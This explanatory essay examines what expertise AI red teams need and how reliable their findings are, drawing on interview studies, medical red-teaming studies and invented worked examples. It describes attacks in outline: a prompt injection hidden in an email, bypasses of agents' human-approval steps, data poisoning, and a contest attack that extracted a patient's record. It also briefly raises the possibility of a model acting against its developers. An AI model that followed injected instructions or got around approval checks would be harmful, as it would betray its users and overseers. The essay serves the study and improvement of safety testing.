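# Professional competence in AI red teaming and when to decline work

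## What do AI red teamers do, and why does their competence matter?

AI red teaming is structured adversarial testing of an AI model, or of a product built on one, to find security flaws and harmful behaviour. Testers act as attackers, or sometimes as ordinary users, and try to make the system fail so that they find problems before other people encounter them. Red teaming is one kind of model evaluation, which is any systematic test of what a model can do or tends to do. Developers rely on the results when they decide whether to release a model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the safety frameworks of leading AI companies commonly require an analysis of the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, and red teaming often informs that analysis.

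AI red teaming takes knowledge of machine learning, computer security, experimental method and the field where the harm would occur. Nobody masters all of these, so every red team has gaps. The value of its findings depends a good deal on whether the team knows where those gaps are.

### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in "red team" comes from a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own troops and red ones for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice from there to the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team stood for the Soviet Union. In computer security, the US Air Force hired James Anderson in 1971 to run "tiger teams" against its MULTICS operating system. His 1972 report set out a method that, according to the security news outlet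 The CyberWire, still underlies penetration testing.

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses. In the security trade, a red team exercise usually runs longer, allows more methods (such as tricking employees), and checks whether the organisation notices the attack and responds. AI researchers adopted the term but dropped much of this meaning. As *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out, red teaming a language model now mostly means probing it for harmful outputs, which does not measure how ready it is to resist an attack.

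The question of who is fit to do this work came up early. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested red team exercises for AI, and its list of open questions included what skills are needed to undermine an AI system and how those skills are distributed. Microsoft set up its AI red team the same year. Most people in AI heard the term only after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted what was then the largest AI red teaming exercise.

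### What changes when the target is an AI system

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on the work of Microsoft's red team, reports that testers who get one harmful answer out of a language model often can't reproduce it, explain it or say how bad it is, as they usually could with a conventional security flaw. The same prompt may bring a harmless answer next time, nobody quite knows why the model gave the harmful one, and reasonable people may disagree about whether it was harmful at all. Because one harmless answer proves very little, testers have to send the same prompt repeatedly. When the Microsoft team checked an image generator for gender bias, it wrote prompts that didn't specify people's gender ("a secretary", "a boss"), sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand.

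AI models are also harder to repair than ordinary software. A programmer can often close a security hole with a small change to the code, but many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of images altered to fool a classifier, which researchers have studied for over a decade with little progress on robustness.

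An AI system can also do harm without anyone breaking in. A chatbot may answer a suicidal user badly, or give false legal advice that a user then relies on in court. This is why people usually distinguish security testing from safety testing, though their definitions differ. Bullwinkel and colleagues classify problems by the type of harm, so stolen data and leaked passwords belong to security, while hate speech, encouragement of self-harm and other harmful content belong to safety. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) classifies them by intent, with deliberate attacks under security and unintended failures under safety. If someone tricks a chatbot into explaining how to commit a crime, the case counts as safety under the first scheme because the harm is harmful content, but as security under the second because the attack is deliberate. A client who orders "safety testing" would therefore benefit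 from asking which definition the supplier uses.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against its own user or operator. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an assistant that summarises a user's inbox. The assistant reads a scammer's email, follows instructions hidden in the text, and shows a malicious link to the user, who did nothing wrong and may never learn what happened.

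Elicitation is technical work to bring out a model's full ability, so that a test does not underestimate it. It measures how much a model can do, while red teaming looks for ways it can go wrong, but in practice the two overlap. A 2025 article on improving AI red teaming from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) notes that people often use the terms interchangeably. Official definitions do not settle what counts as red teaming either. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines the practice as third-party evaluation of safety and security, which, read strictly, would exclude all in-house teams, including Microsoft's.

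### Who does the work

In-house teams are the most visible AI red teams. By October 2024, Microsoft's team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. It looks for risks and leaves the fixes to the product teams. Few companies have such an established team. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) describes red teaming in industry as work that is increasingly spread across policy analysts, product managers, domain experts and AI researchers, and that competes with the next release for attention.

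*AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds that many security providers already offer AI red teaming, though not at the level needed to imitate the most capable state attackers. Governments also have institutes that do this work, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both worked with the company Gray Swan and several AI developers to analyze the results of a public prompt injection contest. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and that at least one attempt succeeded against each model.

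Some red teamers have a different main job. Domain experts specialise in the field where harm could occur, such as medicine, biology, finance or a particular language community. Microsoft's team brought in such experts on several operations because neither its own staff nor an AI grader could judge the answers. At the other end of the range of expertise, organisers recruit crowds of paid workers or volunteers. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found expectations of testers ranging from no stated requirement to a professional licence.

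You can infer almost nothing about a person's skills from the label "AI red teamer". For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did AI red teaming or worked close to it, and more than half had been doing so for less than a year.

### Competence in a person, a team and an organisation

A competent red teamer can find the serious flaws within the agreed scope of work and correctly judge what they find. The judging is easy to overlook. A tester who doesn't know chemistry may get a model to produce a page of confident chemistry and have no idea whether it is dangerous or nonsense. Competence includes recognising when you can't judge a result and saying so.

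A team is competent when its members' skills together cover the job, and a team of very skilled people can still leave gaps. Sinha and colleagues present a review of 69 papers on conventional cyber red teams and 99 on AI red teams. None of the cyber papers recorded a team exploiting an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none recorded the stages in which a security team scans a system and analyses its ordinary vulnerabilities. The split may be less clean in commercial practice, since the review covers published papers. Real products need both kinds of testing. In one of Microsoft's cases, the serious flaw in an AI video tool was an outdated piece of conventional software that gave an attacker a way to internal resources. A team skilled only in prompting would probably have missed it.

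A team can also fall short when its members share the same background. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 practitioners in eight countries, all of whom came from computer science. Fifteen were PhD students, so the sample leans heavily towards universities, but it gives little reason to think that many red teamers come from professions such as nursing or law.

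Even skilled testers do poor tests if their organisation doesn't give them enough time, access and review. In seventeen interviews by Ren and colleagues, eleven interviewees described red teaming that began only once developers had finished the software. One recalled that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win. On a government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers. Elsewhere, the whole red team consisted of four part-time interns. A tester at a social media company worked from a fixed list of keywords, and his team's discussions never went beyond it. The interviews show that a test can be weak for reasons unrelated to the testers' qualifications, but they can't show how common these problems are, because they all took place in one country and some interviewees were recruited through acquaintances.

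### How the choice of testers decides what they look for

CSET's article, which grew out of a December 2024 workshop with academics, officials and companies, points out that a company organising a red team exercise has already predicted what its model might do to the world. That prediction determines whom the company recruits, which scenarios they try and what the developer does with the results. If the prediction leaves out a risk, the team will have the same gap, and the exercise is unlikely to reveal it.

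Suppose a developer worries mainly about biological weapons. It hires biologists, gives them biological scenarios, and learns a lot about that risk. The team would not notice that the model gives dangerous advice about insulin, or that its safeguards weaken in Tagalog. CSET lists several ways such an exercise can go wrong: it can miss harms nobody anticipated, prioritize some harms over others, use testers whose knowledge doesn't match its goals, or use testers who resemble neither the ordinary users nor the skilled attackers they stand in for.

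A red team's tools also narrow its search. A companion article from CSET compares red teaming to hiring people to break into a bank vault. A team given rope and lockpicks will test the building, while one given personnel files will test the staff. If the bank's real problem is a talkative branch manager, the team with lockpicks may find nothing, and the bank may wrongly conclude that it is safe. The bank first has to settle its threat model, which describes who might cause harm, through which weakness and with what result.

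No team is neutral enough to avoid the problem. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and observation at three public events, asks who gets to define problematic behaviour and whose interests the testing protects. A more varied group of testers searches more widely, but someone still chooses who is in the group.

### Why a clean report is hard to read

A clean report, meaning a red-team report that found no serious flaw, can result from either a safe system or a weak test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists among the method's drawbacks that red teams sometimes fail to identify vulnerabilities. From the outside, such a failure looks the same as a safe system.

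Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Say the chance that a product has a serious flaw is 30%. A strong team finds the flaw 80% of the time, a weak team 20% of the time, and neither ever raises a false alarm. Let each team test the same 100 products:

| Invented example, 100 products | Strong team | Weak team |
|---|---|---|
| Products with a serious flaw | 30 | 30 |
| Flaws found | 24 | 6 |
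| Flaws missed | 6 | 24 |
| Clean reports | 76 | 94 |
| Chance of a flaw after a clean report | 6 in 76, about 8% | 24 in 94, about 26% |

A clean report from the strong team lowers the risk from 30% to about 8%. One from the weak team lowers it only to about 26%, so the client has paid for almost nothing. The weak team also gives more clean reports, 94 compared with 76, so a client who wants good news will tend to prefer the weak team.

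Suppose the client does not know which team it has hired and thinks the odds are even. After a clean report, the chance that it hired the weak team is 94 in 170, or about 55%, so the client has learned very little about the team's skill. A finding would be much stronger evidence, because the chance that it hired the strong team would then be 24 in 30, or 80%.

The result also depends on the starting figure. Attackers in CAISI's contest succeeded against all 13 models, so 30% is probably far too low for prompt injection. If the starting figure is 95% (again invented), the chance of a flaw after a clean report is still about 79% with the strong team and 94% with the weak one. The example also gives each team a single success rate, which no real team has. The same people might find most prompt injections and almost no medical errors, which is the same problem that arises in choosing testers.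 Finally, the example assumes there are no false alarms, but real testing can produce them because people dispute what counts as harmful.

Buyers of penetration tests have had trouble judging providers' competence for years. *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem* (Knowles, Baron and McGarr, 2016) reports on interviews with 54 providers, clients and coordinating bodies, mostly in the UK. Clients often could not tell providers apart, even among some that held the recognised industry approvals. One client said it almost felt as though "you need to be an expert yourself to buy an expert". Some providers complained that clients wanted only "a tick in the box". Several clients said that their peers under one mandatory government scheme deliberately narrowed the scope of tests so that testers would find less.

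AI developers face similar temptations. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) observes that red teaming offers reassurance to the public, governments and investors, and a report that finds no problems also reassures the people who wrote it.

A client who cannot judge the testers directly can still ask for more than a verdict. For *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, Ji and Shea-Blymyer interviewed 17 practitioners, who agreed that a report should give the threat model, the method in detail, the harms the testers brought out, and information that helps someone fix them. When the test is of a model's safeguards, CSET also suggests running the same exercise on a version of the model without them. CSET means this as a check on the safeguards, but it would also serve as a check on the testers. If a team cannot get harmful answers from the unguarded model,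 its failure to get them from the guarded one is not evidence that the safeguards work.

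## What expertise does an AI red team need?

Nobody has settled which skills an AI red teamer must have. Javadi, Buxton and colleagues noted in *Artificial Intelligence Red-Teaming* (2024) that the field lacked a clear scope and required competencies, and that red teaming at DEF CON's 2023 contest had amounted to writing clever prompts. Prompt writing is a small part of the work, and depending on the product, a team may also need expertise in machine learning, software security, threat modelling, experimental design, the field where harm could occur, language and culture, law and ethics, and writing usable reports.

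### Machine learning and security

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or piece of a word, at random according to a set of probabilities. This is called sampling, and it is why the same prompt can produce different answers. Developers can adjust how random the choice is. A tester who doesn't know this may turn the randomness down, see the same safe answer twenty times, and pass a product that customers will use with the randomness turned up.

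Testers also need to know how training shapes a model. Many companies fine-tune a model that another firm built, which means training it further on a smaller set of their own examples. Fine-tuning can weaken the refusals that the original developer trained in, so a good test result for the original model doesn't carry over to the fine-tuned one. Sinha and colleagues list other attacks that a team without machine learning knowledge might never think of, such as planting bad examples in the training data or getting a model to reproduce private text it was trained on. Such a team would also struggle to tell the client whether a fault lies in the model, the developer's instructions to it, or a filter that screens its answers.

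Most jobs don't need research-level knowledge, though. One of the eight lessons that Bullwinkel and colleagues drew from red teaming Microsoft's first 100 products is that you don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system. A gradient shows how a small change to the input would change the model's output, and much academic work uses gradients to construct attacks. Real attackers usually use simpler methods. A job does need research-level knowledge if it requires changing the model itself, for example to learn what a criminal could do with a downloadable model.

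Security skills matter most when the model can act. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes twelve months of red teaming on agents, which are AI systems that use other software to carry out multi-step tasks. Many agents ask a person to approve risky actions, and testers exploited ways around that approval more consistently than any other weakness. Some agents asked so often that people stopped reading the requests. In other cases, each step looked harmless, but together the steps did something a reviewer should have stopped. Several attacks started from outside material and caused serious damage, such as stolen data, with no human action beyond starting the agent. Testing the model alone would not have revealed these attacks, because they ran through the whole system.

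Many of the flaws around an agent are also ordinary. Microsoft cites OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework launched in January 2026. A security audit soon after the launch found 512 vulnerabilities, and within the first week more than 1,800 exposed installations were leaking passwords or access keys. A cloud security engineer would look for exposed installations early on, but a tester who worked only through a chat window would not see them.

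### Choosing the tests and counting the results

The same language model might help someone write fiction in one product and summarise patient records in another. Bullwinkel and colleagues use this comparison to show why testers must understand where a system will be used, since a mistake with patient records could do far more damage. Threat modelling includes working out such differences before testing begins. Security teams also describe particular kinds of attacker, including their aims, resources and usual methods, and then imitate them. Sinha and colleagues repeat a common criticism that jailbreak researchers often get a model to reveal something without checking whether a web search would have found it.

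Without a threat model, testers tend to work on whatever is interesting to break. When Ren and colleagues asked red teamers whom they were trying to protect, the answers were vague and inconsistent. One named only the customers of her company's shopping platform, and another named teenagers whose mental state might suffer. An outside expert recalled a manager who told the team to use its imagination and skip any attack already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed it. That assumption is risky because documented attacks are the easiest for a real attacker to try.

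How much a red team can conclude from a test depends on the experimental design. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question 1% of the time. The chance of seeing at least one such answer in n independent tries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, so a tester who asks 50 times has only about a 40% chance of seeing the problem. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 tries. If 50 tries produce no dangerous answer, the true rate could still be almost 6% (at the 95% confidence level). In a product that gets this question 10,000 times a day, that would allow up to about 580 dangerous answers daily.

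The formula assumes that the tries are independent, and they often aren't. An interviewee in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* had used BeaverTails, a popular collection of harmful questions, and found that most of its harmful requests were rewordings of the same few acts. A tester learns a lot about one act from a hundred rewordings, but almost nothing about the others. Single-message tests can also miss failures, because some models that refuse a request at first give way later in the conversation. Nineteen of the study's 22 interviewees sent the model a single message and judged the reply.

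Grading errors are another statistical problem in large tests. No team can read millions of answers, so teams often have a second language model grade them. Several interviewees distrusted these grades, and one saw the score for the same prompt change between runs. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and the grader catches 9 of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It flags about 59 answers in total, of which about 50 are harmless. A team that doesn't check the grader would report a failure rate of nearly 6% when the real rate is 1%.

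### Judging the answers

An AI red team needs someone who can tell whether an answer is dangerous. One computer scientist interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* said that a professional needs to assess whether instructions for making poison gas are accurate. Another had seen models respond to requests for bomb-making instructions with inaccurate or fictional ones, and researchers disagreed on whether those counted as failures. Without a domain expert, a team may flag nonsense as dangerous or miss an answer that is dangerous. Sinha and colleagues advise security teams to consult psychologists or sociologists about harm to users' wellbeing, and chemists or virologists about weapons.

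Domain experts may in turn misjudge how an AI product will work in practice. An engineer at a company building an AI therapy tool told Ren and colleagues that the company had invited psychologists to help. Their questionnaires were sound, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when an AI sent them, and the psychologists didn't know how generative AI works. The company eventually shortened the questionnaires. Experiments are needed to measure how much specialists add to a red team's findings, but these psychologists clearly needed to work with someone who knew the technology.

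A model can fail differently in different languages. An interviewee in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* asked a model in English and in Chinese whether using a mobile phone for a long time would affect his eyesight. In English, the model answered that it would inevitably ruin his sight and added sarcastically that going blind now would save trouble later. In Chinese, it answered that he was worrying unnecessarily and should use his phone freely. A team that read only one of the languages would have missed one of these failures. Another interviewee found that a model could be safe in each language separately but fail when one sentence mixed several.

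Bullwinkel and colleagues found that refusals trained in English carried over surprisingly well when Microsoft's team tested a family of small models in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Safeguards are still sometimes weaker in other languages, so a team has to test each one, and it needs people who can read the answers. According to an April 2025 article in the security outlet SC Media, the members of Microsoft's AI red team speak 17 languages, and 95% of them speak more than one. Very few organisations could match that. Even so, Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* concedes that finding many of the most serious failures takes specialist, multilingual or regional knowledge that no single internal team can fully replicate.

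### Law, ethics and reporting

Some findings depend on a legal question. Two interviewees in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* couldn't tell whether a model that supplied Ed Sheeran's lyrics had infringed copyright. One of them, a computer scientist, also removed 100 copyright prompts from a well-known test set because he disagreed with how its makers had labelled them. He may have been right, but he made that legal judgment on his own. Another interviewee didn't know whether to count prompts about smoking cannabis as harmful, because the law differed between his home country and the country where he worked.

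Law also governs the testing. Before they start, security teams agree rules of engagement with the client that set out the scope, the limits and the testers' legal protection. AI researchers often work without such an agreement, and one interviewee's lab lost its access to OpenAI's models because its red teaming broke the terms of use. Tests that involve people also require ethical judgement. The therapy company in the study by Ren and colleagues tested its product on real users, and when one showed signs of distress, staff contacted the person and arranged for a counsellor. Testers need care too, since they can spend hours reading or watching disturbing material, and most of the companies in the study offered them no formal psychological support.

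A finding does little good if the right people don't learn of it or can't act on it. Sinha and colleagues recall that researchers found a way to extract training data from an OpenAI model and told the company, which fixed the problem. Google later released models with the same weakness. Sinha and colleagues also recommend that testers distinguish a class of weakness from individual examples of it, because a developer may block the one prompt in the report and leave many similar ones working. A good report also states what the team did not test and what it was not qualified to judge. Otherwise, readers will tend to assume that the team checked everything and found it sound.

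### What everyone needs and what one person can supply

Every tester should know enough about sampling to understand that one safe answer proves little. Testers should also know the threat model and the rules of engagement, keep records exact enough for a colleague to repeat the test, and be willing to say "I can't judge this". Those who lack these basics can damage the work of their specialist colleagues. For instance, a doctor who doesn't save the exact prompt may find a dangerous answer that nobody can reproduce.

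One team member or an outside specialist can supply expertise in fine-tuning, cloud security, statistics, law or medicine, but the team has to involve that person early enough. A statistician who arrives after testing can't add missing repetitions, and a lawyer who arrives late can't undo the team's having looked at real people's records. Relying on one person also means nobody can catch that person's mistakes. If a decision to release the product depends on one Spanish speaker's reading of its answers, it is worth paying a second speaker to read a sample.

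### Which of these skills do red teamers have?

Majumdar and colleagues write that many red teamers lack training outside their technical speciality, and that most of those employed by companies have limited proficiency in linguistic, sociocultural, historical, legal or ethical matters. They cite *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, an essay by four Microsoft researchers (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024). The essay says only that employee red teamers "may have little training" in these fields, and states that it doesn't rest on a particular empirical study or on any information internal to Microsoft. "Most" is therefore a stronger claim than the source makes, and no count of red teamers supports it.

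The two interview studies come closer to providing evidence. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* reports interviews with 22 people, from 76 invited and 107 identified as suitable through a search of two large public collections of datasets and papers. None had worked with anyone outside computer science on red teaming, though a few had done so on other research. Twenty treated red teaming as a search through a vast space of possible prompts, an approach that rewards finding many different failures but gives little reason to ask who would be harmed by them.

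Those results fit the claim by Majumdar and colleagues, but they partly reflect how the researchers recruited people. The researchers looked for makers and users of public language datasets and excluded work on security exploits, which left out most of the people who test products for a living. Only three interviewees came from industry.

Ren and colleagues interviewed more people in companies, including in-house testers, contractors and a product manager. One of their 17 participants was a domain expert in risk and crisis management. They excluded two people who tested AI in textile manufacturing because that work concerned faulty cloth rather than harm to users. Neither study measured anyone's skills, so interviewees could have had expertise, such as a law degree, that never came up.

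Many red teams probably lack enough legal, linguistic and cultural knowledge, but nobody knows what share of them do. Microsoft's team is one exception. The company reports that it added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist, among others, though this comes from its own publicity and Microsoft has far more money than most companies.

### Who should learn what?

People in the field disagree about where red teamers should come from. Sinha and colleagues want existing security teams to learn AI. An attacker will use a weakness in either the model or the software around it, so a team that tests only one of them isn't imitating an attacker. Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. Security professionals have decades of practice in agreeing scope and disclosing flaws, and they have already adapted to the internet and to cloud services. They also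 have experience of flaws with no general fix, such as Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors. The industry copes with Spectre by blocking known attacks and making new ones harder.

Employers seem to be moving the same way. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* reports that employers in the G7 countries asked for AI skills in 28.5% of cybersecurity job postings between October 2025 and March 2026, up from 14.2% a year earlier. These postings show what employers hope to find, but the people they hire may still have a lot to learn.

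The argument for starting with machine learning researchers is that a model's behaviour comes from training rather than being written line by line, so people who know how training shapes behaviour can help find rare failures. Some developers also worry that a capable model might itself act against their intentions, in which case there is no outside attacker to imitate. Sinha and colleagues accept that this differs substantially from ordinary security work, though they see a parallel with disloyal employees. Their opponents fear that forcing AI work into security practices would impose the wrong structure while the technology is still changing quickly.

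Others put writers, linguists and affected communities first. People attack a chatbot by writing to it, and whether its answer does harm often depends on who reads it. Gillespie and colleagues point to the early years of social media, when platforms had their own engineers and other employees judge harmful content. Those employees often underestimated the harm to women, racial and ethnic minorities, and people with stigmatised sexual or gender identities. Better programming skills wouldn't have helped, because they didn't recognise the harm when they saw it. Gillespie and colleagues also warn that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation for a company's benefit can easily become exploitative.

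The security field offers the best guidance on how to organise the work but less on how to judge the results, and Sinha and colleagues themselves refer security teams to psychologists and virologists for that. Which expertise to start with depends on the product. A team testing an agent that can move money needs a security engineer before it needs a linguist, while a team testing a companion chatbot for teenagers needs people who know teenagers. Few published exercises seem to combine these kinds of knowledge. Feffer and colleagues list four manual exercises under expert red teamers and nine under domain experts, and only one appears under both.

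### An example: a hospital assistant

Suppose a hospital wants a red team to test an assistant that reads patient records, books appointments and answers patients in English and Spanish. The table lists the main risks, the skill each one requires, and a sign that the team lacks it.

| Risk | Skill needed | Sign that the skill is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A patient sees someone else's record | Application security | Testers ask the chatbot for other people's records, but nobody can say which part of the software checks permissions |
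| Instructions hidden in an uploaded letter make the assistant leak data | Knowledge of prompt injection and tool use | Testers typed every test into the chat window and never put one in a document |
| The assistant cancels or double-books an appointment | Software testing | Testers read the confirmation message and don't look at the calendar |
| A summary leaves out a drug allergy | Clinical knowledge | Testers judge whether the summary reads well and don't compare it with the full record |
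| The assistant plays down symptoms of an emergency | Clinical knowledge | Two testers disagree about an answer and settle it with a web search |
| Spanish answers are less safe than English ones | Fluent Spanish, including medical terms | Testers machine-translate the English prompts and read the answers in translation |
| A dangerous answer appears only rarely | Statistics | The report has "no failures found" but no number of attempts |
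| The test itself exposes private data | Privacy law and ethics | Nobody knows whether the test records belong to real patients |
| The hospital can't repair what the team found | Reporting | The hospital's engineers can't reproduce the problem |

The team doesn't need nine people. A security engineer who knows language models could cover the first three rows, and a bilingual nurse could cover the clinical and Spanish ones, at least for common complaints. Someone would also need the separate skills required to keep the tests away from real appointments.

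Spotting some risks takes two skills. Suppose an assistant writes a Spanish answer about a medicine but leaves in the English word "once", as in "once a day". In Spanish, *once* means eleven. An English-speaking doctor would see nothing wrong with the word, and a translator who knew nothing about the drug might not realise that eleven doses could be harmful. A Spanish-speaking nurse or pharmacist would probably notice the problem, and so might the doctor and the translator if they read the answer together.

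The team also needs expertise in statistics. If it runs 300 independent tests for dangerous advice, 270 in English and 30 in Spanish, and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 1.1% in English and 9.5% in Spanish. Spanish-speaking patients would have much less reason to trust the result, but the hospital wouldn't know this if the report gave only the total of 300.

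## Does specialist expertise change what a red team finds?

Specialists probably help a red team recognise harmful answers, though it is much less clear that they are better than other testers at provoking them. Researchers have run many exercises with doctors, security professionals or paid crowds, but they have rarely compared two kinds of tester on the same AI system under the same conditions. Comparing separate published exercises doesn't settle the question, because the testers usually had different instructions as well as different training.

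### How much the instructions matter

In a 2026 study, Feffer and colleagues kept the tester the same and changed only the red-teaming instructions. They started from five sets that organisations including Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute had used with human red teamers. An AI model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. The same model then wrote 100 attacks from each version. The researchers tried every attack on five target models, and another AI model graded the answers.

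Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions contained worked examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded less often when the instructions explicitly defined harm (15.1% against 18.7%), and less often with medium-length instructions than with short or long ones. Naming a different kind of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, close to the 1.31 for switching to a different target model. The results for examples, definitions and length are less certain because those features came with the five original texts, and something else about the texts might explain the differences.

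The experiment had no human testers, so it can't show what expertise adds, but it does give a reason to distrust comparisons across studies. If a crowd gets one line of instructions and a group of doctors gets a page with examples, a gap of seven percentage points between them might come entirely from the instructions.

Feffer and colleagues also reviewed 38 exercises with human testers. An appendix sorts some of them by participant. Most of those involved domain experts or expert red teamers, but two involved crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks) and one involved the general public. Several of the exercises with domain experts come from medicine, where the specialists' contribution is fairly easy to see.

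### Provoking a failure and recognising one

A tester provokes a failure by writing an input that makes the system go wrong, and recognises one by seeing that the answer is harmful or false. These are separate abilities, and the number of failures in a report is roughly the number provoked multiplied by the share recognised.

In an invented example, lay testers provoke 30 harmful answers and recognise a third of them, while nurses provoke 20 and recognise 80%. The lay testers report 10 failures and the nurses report 16. The nurses provoked fewer failures, but someone who read only the two reports would think they were the better attackers. If the nurses had read the lay testers' transcripts, they would have reported about 24 of the 30 failures in them.

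Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, came close to studying recognition alone. They collected 222 questions of the kind people type into a search engine, such as how to treat a baby with a high fever, and put each to four chatbots in late 2024. Nobody tried to trick the chatbots. Fifteen physicians then judged the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written each one. They found problems in 21.6% of the answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four, and in 43.2% of those from Meta's Llama, the worst. Depending on the chatbot, they rated 5% to 13.5% of the answers as unsafe.

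Laypeople would probably miss many of these errors. One chatbot said that a mother with herpes could feed her baby milk expressed from the affected breast, which could infect the baby. More than one suggested giving water to infants, which can kill them. The most common fault was failing to ask for something a doctor would need to know before answering. A careful lay tester can look up a claim in an answer, but noticing that a question is missing takes some medical knowledge. No lay group judged the same answers, so the study can't show how many of the problems laypeople would have caught.

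In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) also had people write the inputs. They brought together 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals, and put at least one clinician and one computer scientist at each table. The teams wrote 376 prompts based on realistic medical work. Across four versions of ChatGPT, 20.1% of the 1,504 answers were inappropriate, meaning unsafe, inaccurate, biased or in breach of privacy.

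Some of the failures were obvious and some were not. Asked for the due date of a patient whose last period had started on 1 September, GPT-3.5 gave 30 November. Nearly anyone can see this is wrong. In another case, the model was given a patient's notes and answered that the patient was receiving nothing to prevent blood clots. The notes mentioned "SCDs", which are inflatable sleeves that doctors use for that purpose. A tester who didn't know the abbreviation would probably have let the answer through.

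The organisers noticed that participants with medical backgrounds contributed realistic and ethically difficult cases, while technical participants knew ways to push a model to its limits. This was an impression, since the organisers didn't report how many failures each kind of participant provoked. They also suggest studying whether clinicians' level of expertise in a subject affects how they ask about it, and whether that changes the answers. Nobody at the event had tested this.

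A smaller workshop suggests that specialists can help provoke failures too. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes how 46 people, 18 of them with clinical backgrounds, spent about two hours testing four models in mixed groups. The paper reports 32 prompts that led to potentially harmful answers. In one case, a participant uploaded the same spinal X-ray twice, labelling the copies as before and after surgery, and GPT-4o described a significant improvement. It may well have taken a clinician to think of this test, even though recognising the failure required no medical knowledge.

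In another case, GPT-4o suggested a total knee replacement for a 79-year-old woman whose symptoms probably came from sciatica or another condition that the operation wouldn't help. That answer sounds reasonable to someone who doesn't know what else causes knee pain. The workshop's results don't show how often the models failed, because participants recorded only the bad answers.

*Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues at Bloomberg, 2025) lists risks specific to investment firms and their suppliers. The researchers used material from red teaming to test general-purpose guardrails, which screen a model's inputs and outputs. The guardrails missed most of the listed risks.

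A general idea of harm would fall short here. An answer can be polite and accurate and still use confidential information that would move a share price. One well-known safety benchmark accepts specialised advice if the model adds a disclaimer, but a broker may have to meet stricter rules. The comparison favours the specialists, because the Bloomberg team scored the filters on categories it wrote itself. It also tested software rather than lay testers, who might have done better.

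### What outsiders do well

Open competitions show how much people can break without specialist knowledge of the field where the harm would occur. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a prize contest on Gray Swan's online platform, which Feffer and colleagues list among exercises with 1,000 or more red teamers. In one example, an attacker got an AI assistant to open and disclose another patient's medical record. Judging that result doesn't require a doctor, only a check of whether the attacker received the record. Results from the prompt injection contest that CAISI analysed can also be judged without a specialist.

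Contests like these work well when the organisers can define success precisely in advance. They are less informative about answers that take subject knowledge to judge. The successful attackers may also be specialists, even when anyone can enter. The Gray Swan contest set out to attract security researchers, who specialise in provoking failures even if they know nothing about medicine.

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic's researchers asked crowdworkers to make an AI assistant behave badly. Some of the attacks needed domain expertise to evaluate, and the researchers weren't sure that the workers had it. They suggested letting workers mark the attacks that a specialist ought to assess. In their own informal testing, the researchers also found successful kinds of attack that were missing from the crowdworkers' data.

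Outsiders don't know which details to mention, an advantage that specialists find hard to imitate. All four chatbots in the study by Draelos and colleagues gave a poor answer to the question "What should you do when you're pregnant and you bleed?" The right advice depends on how far along the pregnancy is. An obstetrician writing a test prompt might include the number of weeks out of habit and so never see the failure. Patients often leave such details out. A hospital that lets only doctors write the test prompts for its patient chatbot is therefore likely to miss some of the chatbot's failures.

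### What a fair comparison needs

None of the three medical studies compared specialists with lay testers. Draelos and colleagues had only physicians judge the answers, and the other two teams mixed clinicians with technical people and reported the results together. Mixing the two groups is a sensible way to find flaws, but it makes it impossible to tell afterwards who contributed what.

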